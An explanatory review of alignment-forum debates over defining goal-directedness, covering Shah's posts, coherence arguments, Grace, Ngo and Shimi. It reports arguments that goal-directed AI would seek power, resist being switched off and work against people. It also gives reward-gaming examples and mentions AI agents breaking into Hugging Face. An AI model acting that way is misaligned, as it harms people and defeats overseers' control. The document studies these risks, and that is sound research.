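# Literature reviews of goal-directedness in AI alignment forum writing, and whether later definitions used them

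## What goal-directedness means and why alignment writers wanted it defined

A system is goal-directed if it aims at some goal. A chess program that plays to win seems goal-directed and a pocket calculator does not, but researchers disagree about what makes the difference. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the debate over its meaning took place on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The researcher Rohin Shah gathered the competing answers there in a set of posts in 2018 and 2019, and Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman did the same in a literature review published in January 2021.

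Many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe assume a system that pursues a goal, so whether they apply to a given system depends on what counts as pursuing one. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, raised the possibility that people will build "tool AIs", which follow instructions well but have no goals of their own. Someone who hopes to avoid the danger by building tool AIs needs to be able to tell when they have built one.

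### The argument from a misspecified goal

Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, put the best-known argument of this type into a single sentence and called it the Misspecified Goal argument. At greater length it goes like this:

1. A very intelligent AI system will have a goal and will make long-term plans to achieve it.
2. That goal will differ, at least slightly, from what its designers wanted.
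3. Resources, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so the system will try to get them and keep them.
4. People will then be in its way, and it will work against them.

For the second step, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because mass human trials are the fastest route to a cure. Small versions of this mistake have happened. One agent was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned the goal of collecting keys. Its success in training hid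 this problem, but in a setting with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests.

The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, power above all, serve a very wide range of ends. Thorstad thinks people move too quickly from "power would help with this goal" to "an agent with this goal will seek power", and then to "it will seek enough power to disempower humanity". Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank. The first inference often relies on the assumption that artificial agents are well modeled as having goals and optimizing for them, which Thorstad notes may not be obvious. Thorstad also doubts that misspecification will be as extreme as in Russell's story, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked, declined to infect anyone to speed up cancer research. That answer is weak evidence of what a system would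 do if it had the means to act, but the objection to these inferences doesn't depend on it.

So the argument relies on a notion of goal pursuit in its first and third steps, but it may not be the same notion in both. Katja Grace (2022) raised this problem in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. There are economic reasons to expect goal-directed AI, since customers would like to name an objective and have a machine bring it about, but a machine could do this while being goal-directed in only a fairly weak sense. Grace imagines a household robot that reliably tidies the house using a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot tends to produce tidy houses, but it has no tendency to look for strange new ways of doing so, and it would not buy up property to secure its cleaning supplies. A drive to control everything follows much more readily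 from a strict notion, on which the system always does whatever scores best by one fixed standard. If markets reward only the weak kind of goal-directedness, the first step can be true even if the third is false.

Grace doesn't think this settles the matter. Perfect maximizing is too hard to compute, so every physical system falls short of it, including humans, who are already close enough to be alarming. On this view, systems lie on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end, and the open questions are how far along it disaster begins and how far along it AI development will go. Both questions remain unclear until someone defines what the spectrum measures.

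A commenter under Shah's post offered a version of the argument that starts from human incentives instead of the claim that intelligence brings goals with it. The commenter argued that some humans pursue goals and will be tempted to build agents that are better at achieving goals than they are, and that their rivals will then have to build such agents too. If nobody knows by then how to specify the goals correctly, the agents will end up steering the future toward the wrong ones. Shah thought this was a good argument, and also agreed with the original argument on the condition that the AI has goals, but questioned whether it would have them.

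### The basic terms

The debate borrows a few technical terms, and the game of tic-tac-toe is enough to illustrate most of them.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. "Take the center if it is free, otherwise a free corner, otherwise any free square" is a policy for tic-tac-toe.

A *utility function* assigns each state or history of the world a number representing how much the agent prefers it. A player might assign 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. A move that guarantees a draw has expected utility 0.5. A move with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the gamble.

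The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed computer M. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K, because a one-line loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, and no algorithm can compute K for every object. Many writers feel that a real goal ought to be simple, so that "win the game" counts as a goal but "make exactly the moves in this long list" does not. K does not reliably separate the two, however. A table of perfect tic-tac-toe moves has thousands of entries but a small K, because a short program can work out the best moves and print the whole table.

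That table comes from Shah's main example, which compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the minimax algorithm, which searches the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its moves in a stored table. They play identically, yet most people would say that only the minimax player is trying to win. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly because it computes its moves from the current rules. The table player keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

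A *behavioral definition* of goal-directedness depends only on what a system does across situations. It can distinguish Shah's two players if the situations include the reversed game, but it could not distinguish the minimax player from a much larger table with the right moves for every variant of the rules. A *structural* or *mechanistic* definition could, because it depends on how the system works inside, such as whether it stores a goal and searches for plans to reach it. Mark Xu (2021) drew an analogy from the theory of computation in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. A nondeterministic automaton is a simple abstract machine that may have several permitted next steps, and for every such machine there is an ordinary deterministic one that accepts exactly the same inputs. The inputs a machine accepts are therefore not enough to define what it means for the machine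 to *be* a nondeterministic automaton.

The forum's reference entry, LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, allows for both approaches. It describes agents that represent a desired end state and plan how to reach it, and agents with no stored goal whose policy still pushes their surroundings towards a certain state. The same division also appears in academic philosophy. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025) examined the assumptions behind behavioral and mechanistic approaches and concluded that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively.

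Much of the behavioral side goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the *physical stance* toward a chess computer means working out its next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it works as its makers intended, so that a program built to look five moves ahead will miss a trap six moves deep. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, one that wants to win and sees that its opponent's queen is undefended, so it will take the queen. The intentional stance takes by far the least work, and for a strong chess program it may be the only practical option. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the full sense, whatever is going on inside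 it.

In these terms, one of Shah's worries about the Misspecified Goal argument is that people may take the intentional stance towards a clever machine only because they don't yet know how it works. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, looked from outside as if it wanted to win. Anyone who knew that it had learned by playing against copies of itself could also predict that it would probably cope badly with tricks the copies had never tried, such as standing still to turn invisible. If "it pursues a goal" is only an uninformed observer's best guess, it is poor reasoning to extend that guess to a superintelligence and deduce a struggle for power. The deduction is much stronger if the phrase accurately describes how the system will behave in new situations.

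### What a definition and a review were for

Adam Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020) examined how a clearer concept of goal-directedness could help each of the main research programs in alignment. Some programs rely on a human or machine overseer to monitor an AI system during training, and the overseer can check for dangerous goal pursuit only if it has some specification of what to look for. Others represent goals as utility functions, which are so general that knowing a system maximizes one reveals little about whether it follows a goal in the ordinary sense. Shimi also discussed mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to meet some objective, possibly not the one their designers trained for. Much of the reasoning about them assumed that the model stores its objective explicitly, and Shimi asked whether that reasoning still holds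 for a goal-directed model without an explicitly stored objective.

Shimi's aim was "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Nate Soares, then its director, explained it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A mathematical definition would do, but so would an agreed list of examples with different degrees of goal-directedness, or a list of properties tied to people's intuitions. Demand for a clearer concept has continued. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues wanted to measure goal-directedness partly because many concerns about harm from AI involve it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) describes goal-directed behavior as increasingly central to debates about advanced AI.

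A literature review could help even if the reviewer doesn't know what goal-directedness is. It could collect the cases that any definition has to get right, like the table player and the thermostat, so that authors stop testing their proposals only on examples that suit them. It could then turn the intuitions behind those cases into tests that a definition might fail, and apply the same tests to the existing proposals. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a new definition is an improvement or just different. The tests would only help, though, if later authors used them.

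### Publishing on the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. Members write posts and comments, and readers vote them up or down, which produces a score called karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, votes from members with more karma count for more, and any member can arrange posts into an ordered set called a sequence. The AI Alignment Forum opened on October 29, 2018, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The LessWrong team built it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong.

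The newer forum, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective about who may post. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and everyone else's submissions were accepted or rejected within three days. The FAQ presented immediate publication, with readers' votes serving as peer review, as an advantage over journals. Neither forum requires authors to go through referees or cite earlier work. A journal referee can ask why a paper on goal-directedness ignores the existing tests, but on the forums that question comes up only if a commenter raises it. *An Alignment Journal*, which announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field, called peer review a crucial public good.

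The forum software automatically lists, under each post, the later posts and comments that link to it. Members call these links pingbacks. Raemon (2023), in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, ranked posts by these links to find out which ones "got cited the most". A commenter pointed out that the ranking would look quite different without authors' links to their own work.

### Citing, using and starting afresh

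A later work can relate to a review in three ways. It *cites* the review if it links to it or names it. It *uses* the review if it applies, revises or rejects the review's tests for a definition, for example by checking its own definition against the generalization test or by explaining why that test is mistaken. It *starts afresh* if it sets its own tests for a definition without reference to the review.

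A link to a post shows only that the linking work cites it. The pingback list under Shah's first post has 38 entries, the latest from February 2026. They include an open thread for feedback about the LessWrong website and Shah's own next post, published two days later. Seven are comments, and four posts appear twice because their authors also put them on a sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of the remaining authors did build on Shah's ideas, but finding out which ones requires reading their work.

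Journal references have the same weakness. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors rated how much references had influenced their papers. Of 17,154 references, they rated 54% as "minor" or "very minor", the two lowest classes, and "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. The share may be different for forum links, though a link takes even less effort to add. Citation researchers have long allowed for this. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) describes a 1975 scheme by Chubin and Moitra that classes citations as "perfunctory" when an author mentions a paper as related without further comment. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) likewise separates cited work that an author builds on from work that is merely related. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) takes the relevant question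 to be whether the citing author used the publication.

A text can also draw on earlier work without citing it. Shah's posts belong to a sequence on value learning that the Alignment Forum recommends to newcomers, so an author may have absorbed the tic-tac-toe example years before writing and see no need to link to it. "Starts afresh" therefore describes only the text, and its author may still have read the earlier work.

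## Rohin Shah's posts of 2018–2019 and the replies to them

Shah published four posts on goal-directedness between December 2018 and January 2019, as a chapter of the value learning sequence. In them, Shah argued that intelligence alone does not give a system goals, that people may well build systems with goals anyway, and that researchers should therefore look for useful designs that lack goals. Others replied to almost every step of the argument, and some of the replies changed Shah's mind.

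### Tic-tac-toe and the lack of a definition

A single position is enough to separate the minimax player from the lookup table. It is X's turn, and the squares a, b and c are empty:

```
X | X | a
O | O | b
c | O | X
```

If both sides play their best from here, X's three moves lead to these results:

| X's move | Three in a row wins | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| a | X wins | X loses |
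| b | Draw | X loses |
| c | X loses | Draw |

Under the usual rules, both players choose a, which completes the top row. After the reversal, the minimax player works through the moves again and chooses c, because a loses at once and b lets O take c, leaving X with only a to play. The table still lists a for this position, so the table player loses.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah took this to show that when people say a system pursues a goal, they are predicting how it will behave in circumstances it hasn't met before. The fear that an AI system will stop people from switching it off is such a prediction, since nobody has yet tried to switch that system off. Shah therefore suggested that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, you can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

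This isn't yet a definition, because it depends on what counts as a goal. Shah wanted "human well-being" to count, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admitted he didn't know how to separate them in theory. Without a way to separate them, the table player also passes the test, because anyone who assumes its goal is to follow its table will predict its moves perfectly, before and after the reversal.

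Finding a search process inside a system doesn't show that it is goal-directed either. An agent that scores its possible actions and takes the best one usually seems goal-directed, but an agent that searches for actions starting with the letter A works the same way and doesn't. Many humans are goal-directed, yet Shah didn't think their brains have a built-in goal that they consult when choosing. He ended the post with some intuitions about goal-directedness but didn't define it.

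One commenter suggested that the table does involve a goal, that of whoever produced it. Shah agreed that some goal has to determine which of the possible moves are in the table, but replied that this goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

Shah's other two intuitions concern power and ignorance. Instrumental convergence suggests that one might recognize goal-directed agents by their tendency to seek power. Shah treated this tendency as a consequence of goal-directedness, not its defining trait, because power helps with many goals, while a goal-directed agent pursues a particular one. The minimax player fits this view because it seems to be trying to win but acquires no power.

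Shah worried that people may talk of goals only until they understand the mechanism, a pattern with parallels outside AI. Someone who can instantly name the weekday of any date seems less brilliant after explaining the trick. People once attributed the complexity of living things to a designer, but the theory of natural selection replaced that explanation and makes better predictions, for instance about how long an evolutionary change should take. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse an argument for AI risk that openly rested on ignorance, but suspected that some people were relying on one without noticing.

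### Agents that serve another agent's goal

In the first post, Shah originally described searching for the best action as sufficient for goal-directedness. A commenter pointed out that this would include approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed as an alternative to goal-directed agents. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer, after long thought, would rate each possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Shah agreed that the sentence was wrong and changed it.

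Shah also added a note to the post saying that agents which show goal-directed behavior only because they are looking at some other agent are not goal-directed themselves. The reasoning appears in a discussion under the third post. If an assistant is helping someone plan a trip to Rome, and switches to Lisbon when that person does, it was aiming at whatever its user wanted rather than at Rome. Shah expected such an assistant to lack the usual drives to protect itself and its current goal.

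Commenters objected that an imitator of a goal-directed person can only predict what that person would do in a new situation by doing the same sort of goal-directed reasoning. They also objected that a neural network that learned from someone planning for Rome, and then stopped learning, would probably go on planning for Rome. Shah accepted the second point and explained that the claim was about a system that keeps learning from its human. Such a system is unsure what the human wants, and Shah thought this uncertainty would remove much of its reason to resist being switched off.

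A later commenter made the more basic objection that "do what this other agent likes" is obviously a goal, and that any definition excluding it just adds an exception. The commenter thought an exception was acceptable for the agent that likes the letter A, because its criterion depends on what its actions are called and not on what they do. Approval-directed agents don't have such an odd criterion. Shah broadly agreed, described this as a change of view, and said that "not goal-directed" was no longer the right label for an agent that pursues other agents' goals, though the distinction still seemed important. The note remains in the post, so someone who reads the post without its comments won't learn that Shah has given up the view.

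### Every behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) rejects the existing proposal that a system is goal-directed if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. It also rejects a popular argument that uses this definition.

The argument starts from cases like that of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple, pays to swap it for a cherry, then pays to swap the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. It has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Such arguments, called coherence arguments, suggest that anyone with inconsistent preferences can be led into a loss. In the best-known theorem in the area, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent can compare any two gambles,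 has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions called continuity and independence, then its preferences match the maximization of expected utility for some utility function.

Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. If humans could spot an inconsistency that left a superintelligence worse off, the superintelligence could presumably spot it too and fix it. Many people concluded that a superintelligence must look like an expected utility maximizer and would therefore be dangerous.

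Shah objects that any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. For example, a robot that can twitch left, twitch right or stay still at each of three moments has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible histories. If it goes left, left, right, it perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other 26. A function like this exists for every history, so learning that the robot maximizes some utility function rules out none of them.

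By contrast, the claim can be false if someone names the function in advance. For example, a function that gives one point for each twitch, in either direction, reaches its maximum in only 8 of the 27 histories. An observer who sees the robot stay still even once knows that it did not maximize that function.

Shah's own version covers a whole policy. It sets *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise, so the policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. A commenter who had worked on an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that if the process can end, an agent might do better under this *U* by deviating once to avoid the ending and then collecting more points. The commenter said utility should therefore stay at 0 after the first deviation. Shah had assumed a process that never ends, where either version works.

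The robot in Shah's example is a random number generator connected to some motors. One commenter worried that it would gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but this robot doesn't *want* to twitch. If it breaks down, a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that exact moment fits its behavior perfectly.

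The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. In a later comment, Shah described it as a way to compress the description of an agent's choices. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but a single ranking of the 10 can describe an agent that never prefers in circles. Once gambles are allowed there are infinitely many options, and the theorem shows that 10 numbers are still enough, though it doesn't restrict what those numbers are. Shah also asked readers to imagine an AI that can predict everything with certainty. Such an AI doesn't need probabilities, so nearly all that remains of the theorem is that its preferences don't go in circles, and it would be very strange if that alone implied a catastrophe.

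The same reasoning weakens the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The famous disasters come from functions that get a high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and such functions are a small and unusual part of all possible functions.

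Shah distinguished two arguments that AI systems will have goals. One is based on their intelligence alone, and the other on facts about what people are likely to build. In the second post, Shah argued only against the argument from intelligence, leaving the other for the third post.

### Attempts to put the content back

The robot's utility function works because it treats every detail of a history as something an agent might care about. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the forums, proposed treating histories as the same outcome whenever no optimizing process in our part of the universe would be likely to care about the difference between them. Presumably none cares whether the robot goes left-left-right or right-left-left, so both sequences must get the same utility. A utility function then can't reward only the robot's exact sequence, and the claim that "sufficiently optimized agents appear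 coherent" is no longer trivially true.

Dai made this proposal in a comment on Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), which reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Ngo noted that the theorem concerns an agent's hypothetical choices at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what we would observe an agent doing over time. Applying coherence to observed behavior requires deciding what the agent's preferences are about, and Ngo considered two options.

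Preferences could be about *states*, meaning snapshots of the world. In that case, someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco looks incoherent, because they have spent $150 to end up in the same place. But preferences about states can't express some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. This can't be a preference about any single snapshot, because the world in a given year may contain no record of earlier readers.

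Preferences could instead be about whole histories, or *trajectories*. The author's goal then makes sense, but so does the expensive trip, since the traveler may like going in circles. As Shah had said, any observed sequence of actions is coherent under this option.

Ngo then showed that defining coherence by preferences over states has the same problem. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. An agent with strange enough initial beliefs can justify any finite series of actions. And the traveler never returns to exactly the same state, being slightly older each time. One can rule out such cases by hand, but then the mathematics no longer supports the conclusion. Ngo preferred to give up on formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and use Shah's "goal-directedness", which is at least explicitly subjective. On a personal blog, Ngo later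 added a note doubting that the two definitions were useful, but standing by the post's general argument.

Indifference is also a problem for Dai's proposal, because a utility function that rates all outcomes equally still fits the robot. Ngo's own reply was that Dai's argument depends on facts about which goals we should expect to find in the world, and that if we have those facts, coherence arguments don't help much.

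Dai also questioned whether Yudkowsky had ever made the argument that Shah was attacking, and linked to a page where Yudkowsky allowed that a powerful mind might not be highly optimized. Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability there that an AI powerful enough to matter for human survival would have been under strong, general optimization pressure. Shah conceded that "intelligence implies goal-directedness" was a bad summary of the argument he was attacking, and restated it as "intelligence implies expected utility maximization", which is true but vacuous. He still thought the mistaken inference was common among people worried about AI and worth correcting, regardless of who had first made it.

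Adam Shimi, in a 2021 exchange with Ngo, expected that restricting the class of utility functions, partly on the basis of how cognition works, would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. Suppose the robot's utility function can only be its number of left twitches, its number of right twitches or the number of moments it spends still. Only three of the 27 histories maximize any of these, and left-left-right isn't among them. Saying that the robot maximizes an allowed function is then a strong claim, but someone has to justify the list. Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, which came up in the comments on Shah's post, avoids choosing a list by drawing reward functions at random. Turner proved that a far-sighted agent with a typical reward function tends to steer toward situations that keep more final states within reach. The twitching robot is still possible on this approach,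 but its reward function is very untypical. The proof doesn't show whether the reward functions engineers write resemble random ones.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection. Anything *can* be modeled as a utility maximizer, but this is rarely the best way to model it. A very short program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, computes the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one favored by the robot's peculiar utility function is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, by contrast, is far easier to predict by asking what you would do if you wanted to win than by working through its source code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts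 it models it as a utility maximizer, and that it *seems* goal-directed to you if modeling it that way is your most efficient way to predict it. The 2021 review included this idea among the definitions it marked.

Shah replied that the proposal resembled the first post's point about ignorance and proved too much as an argument for AI risk. He wrote that many of his relatives can do no better than to treat their laptops as wanting things, and they shouldn't conclude that the laptops will take over the world. This objection works against the observer-dependent definition, but less well against the shortest-program definition, which does not depend on what his relatives know. Another commenter raised a difficulty for both definitions. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modeled as a utility maximizer, you may need to work out in detail how it would behave, and by then you could check directly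 whether it would deceive you.

### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that Shah had asked the wrong question, because coherence can make some behaviors more likely than others even though it is logically compatible with all of them. Grace also argued that coherence depends on whether an agent's behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't establish coherence by finding a utility function that fits the behavior.

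Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening visits that the $5 membership already covered. Some utility function fits this sequence perfectly. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these wants inconsistently, it has a reason of its own to change. Its makers and users also have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors would have an advantage over it.

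Grace used an example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show how there can be real preferences behind behavior. One couple is happily chatting, and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace then had to show that removing inconsistencies leads toward goals rather than elaborate twitching. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as a car makes better progress when two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns at the wheel. Grace offered these as plausible guesses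 and acknowledged that little is known about how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments also may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences.

Shah replied in the comments that Grace had misunderstood which claim Shah was disputing. Shah accepted that coherence arguments work well enough for an agent that already cares about something reasonably simple, but denied that they can show that an intelligent system must care about anything. Shah thought it questionable at best whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace then distinguished *weakly* having goals, which means having some sort of drive toward something at least some of the time, from *strongly* having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The two agreed that coherence can push a system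 from weak goals toward strong ones, that nobody knows how strong this push is, and that it probably doesn't affect a system with no goals. Grace wrote up the result as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved it.

Ngo did not think this settled the matter, because nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent utility maximizer. He drew an analogy with video games, where characters have health points and die when these reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in certain games, but it would be unclear what they meant for a human patient. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that a proof that doctors should triage patients as if they had health points would be a great advance, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that it might help with triage, but expected bad results from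 anyone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. His objection about undefined terms also applies to Shah's and Grace's compromise, since "weakly has goals" is no better defined than "goal-directed".

The exchange also led to a new title for Shah's post, "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior". Rob Bensinger had suggested that readers were taking "imply" in the original title to mean "make likely", and that "entail" would be clearer.

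### Whether people will build goal-directed agents

In his third post, from January 2019, Shah reviewed reasons to expect that people would give AI systems goals even if intelligence doesn't guarantee them. He found several of these reasons good but none conclusive.

The main reason to build goal-directed machines is economic, since people want machines to help them achieve their goals. Shah replied that this only requires the human and the machine *together* to be directed at a goal. A person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan for that day and no further. Shah claimed that this arrangement could be very powerful without the machine having long-term goals, but not that it would be safe. Another reason is that goal-directed systems can find solutions no human would have thought of, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did with move 37. Shah considered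 this a good argument but, given the dangers, thought it worth looking for other ways to get the same benefit.

Shah gave less weight to the observation that humans, the only generally intelligent agents we know, are goal-directed. His reasons were that humans are a sample of one, or a few more if we count clever animals such as octopuses, and that evolution produced all of them by a blind search that engineers need not copy. One commenter gave other reasons people might build goal-directed AI. They might want an AI with fixed goals to protect their values from manipulation or gradual corruption, and rival groups might cooperate by building an agent that verifiably represents a mixture of their values.

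The argument that has changed most since then is about whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, would produce goal-directed agents. In 2019 Shah pointed out that the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked in training, and had reason to care only about the current episode, a single run of the task. Training a chief executive this way would require letting the system run companies badly many times. Shah guessed that something other than plain reinforcement learning would be needed, and that this other method might not produce goals. Shah later said that reinforcement learning now seemed more likely to lead to general intelligence, and that powerful systems with goals therefore seemed more likely too.

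In a 2026 comment under Shah's second post, Yudkowsky defended the original coherence argument mainly by appealing to training. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could in principle have an enormous preference for histories in which it trades in circles, but that training an AI on how things turn out would penalize circular strategies and so remove such preferences. Yudkowsky cited that year's break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of what such training leads to. A commenter replied that the argument for danger needs both a reason to think that the AI cares about outcomes and an argument that a capable agent that cares about outcomes is dangerous. Coherence arguments help only with the second part, the commenter said. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good way to supply the first, but Shah had claimed only that something must supply it. That seems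 right, and it makes the dispute depend much more on how companies train their systems than on any theorem.

### Safety without goals

Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) draws the practical conclusion. Shah had entered the field assuming that the task was to give an AI the right utility function, and blamed this on writing about AI risk that took a goal-directed AI for granted without saying so. The post lists some other models to consider:

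- An AI that carries out requests with common sense, and so wouldn't stop its user from changing the request.
- A "corrigible" AI, roughly one that helps people to correct it.
- A large collection of AI services, each working on a limited task for a limited time.

One can describe each of these as pursuing a single goal, such as "follow orders without doing anything people would consider crazy". Shah resisted this description because it invites the old reply that a slight error in the goal would be fatal. Shah hoped for systems whose good behavior is part of how they reason, with no separate goal to get wrong, but did not claim to know how to build them.

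A commenter was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed agents and the alternatives. The commenter argued that goal-directed agents already have a body of theory and are efficient without further effort, whereas the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe. The alternatives also keep humans in charge, and humans can be manipulated or corrupted. Shah mostly agreed with these points but remained more optimistic about agents without goals. When the commenter added that a theory also helps people think less confusedly, Shah strongly agreed and called the lack of one the biggest drawback of trying to build agents without goals. Shah still thought that an adequate solution without a full theory would probably be enough, and that companies might avoid goal-directed systems if convinced of the danger.

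Another exchange shows how hard it is to distinguish goal-directed AI from other AI. A commenter offered programs that prove or disprove logical statements as a clear example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but noted that if someone asks such a program which action would maximize a certain function and then acts on the answer, the resulting behavior is goal-directed.

Some years later, in the discussion under Grace's post, Shah proposed setting the term "goal-directed" aside and looking instead for a particular kind of thinking, in which a system considers various plans, predicts their consequences, rates them by some simple but misaligned standard and carries out the highest-rated one. This describes how a system works inside, whereas the 2018 suggestion was about predicting what it does. An AI that predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people, without rating the plans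 or carrying them out, would not think in this way but would still be very useful.

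## The five tests in the 2021 literature review

Shah's posts relied on an intuitive idea of goal-directedness. In 2020 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo, Joe Collman and Sabrina Tang started looking for a more formal account. Shimi, Collman and colleagues collected their first attempts in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* and warned that the posts were unpolished and mostly gave their individual writers' views. Several of the ideas reappear in the literature review that three of the four published in January 2021.

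### The exploratory posts of 2020

In June 2020 Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on behavior. People ask whether a system is goal-directed because they want to predict its safety and usefulness, which depend only on what it does. Two systems that would act the same in every possible situation are therefore equally goal-directed, even if one is an enormous lookup table. Looking inside a system is still the practical way to find out what it would do, since nobody can watch it in every situation.

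A commenter replied that a property can help to predict behavior without behavior defining it. Knowing that someone is angry helps you predict whether they will hit you, but two people can be equally angry and only one dangerous, because the other is tired and goes to bed. Shimi conceded that the argument probably failed but kept the conclusion. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021) restates it as the claim that people care about goal-directedness because they worry about a certain range of behaviors.

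Shimi's *Focus* (2020) aimed to distinguish trying from succeeding. The Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its successor AlphaZero, but Shimi didn't think this made AlphaGo any less directed at winning. To measure how hard a system is trying, Shimi suggested giving a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. The next step is to collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including the clumsy ones from partway through training. The closer a system's policy is to this collection, the more "focused" it is on the goal.

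Shimi pointed out a flaw in the construction. If it requires no training, any policy can serve as its own starting point, and every system counts as perfectly focused on every goal. Shimi proposed requiring enough training to visit every state at least once. Shah objected with the example of someone who wants to eat sweet things, tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A policy trained on every state would avoid the fruit, so the person would count as less focused on sweetness merely for not knowing it was bitter. Shimi accepted the objection and began to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right tool, but still expected that some method could measure effort separately from success.

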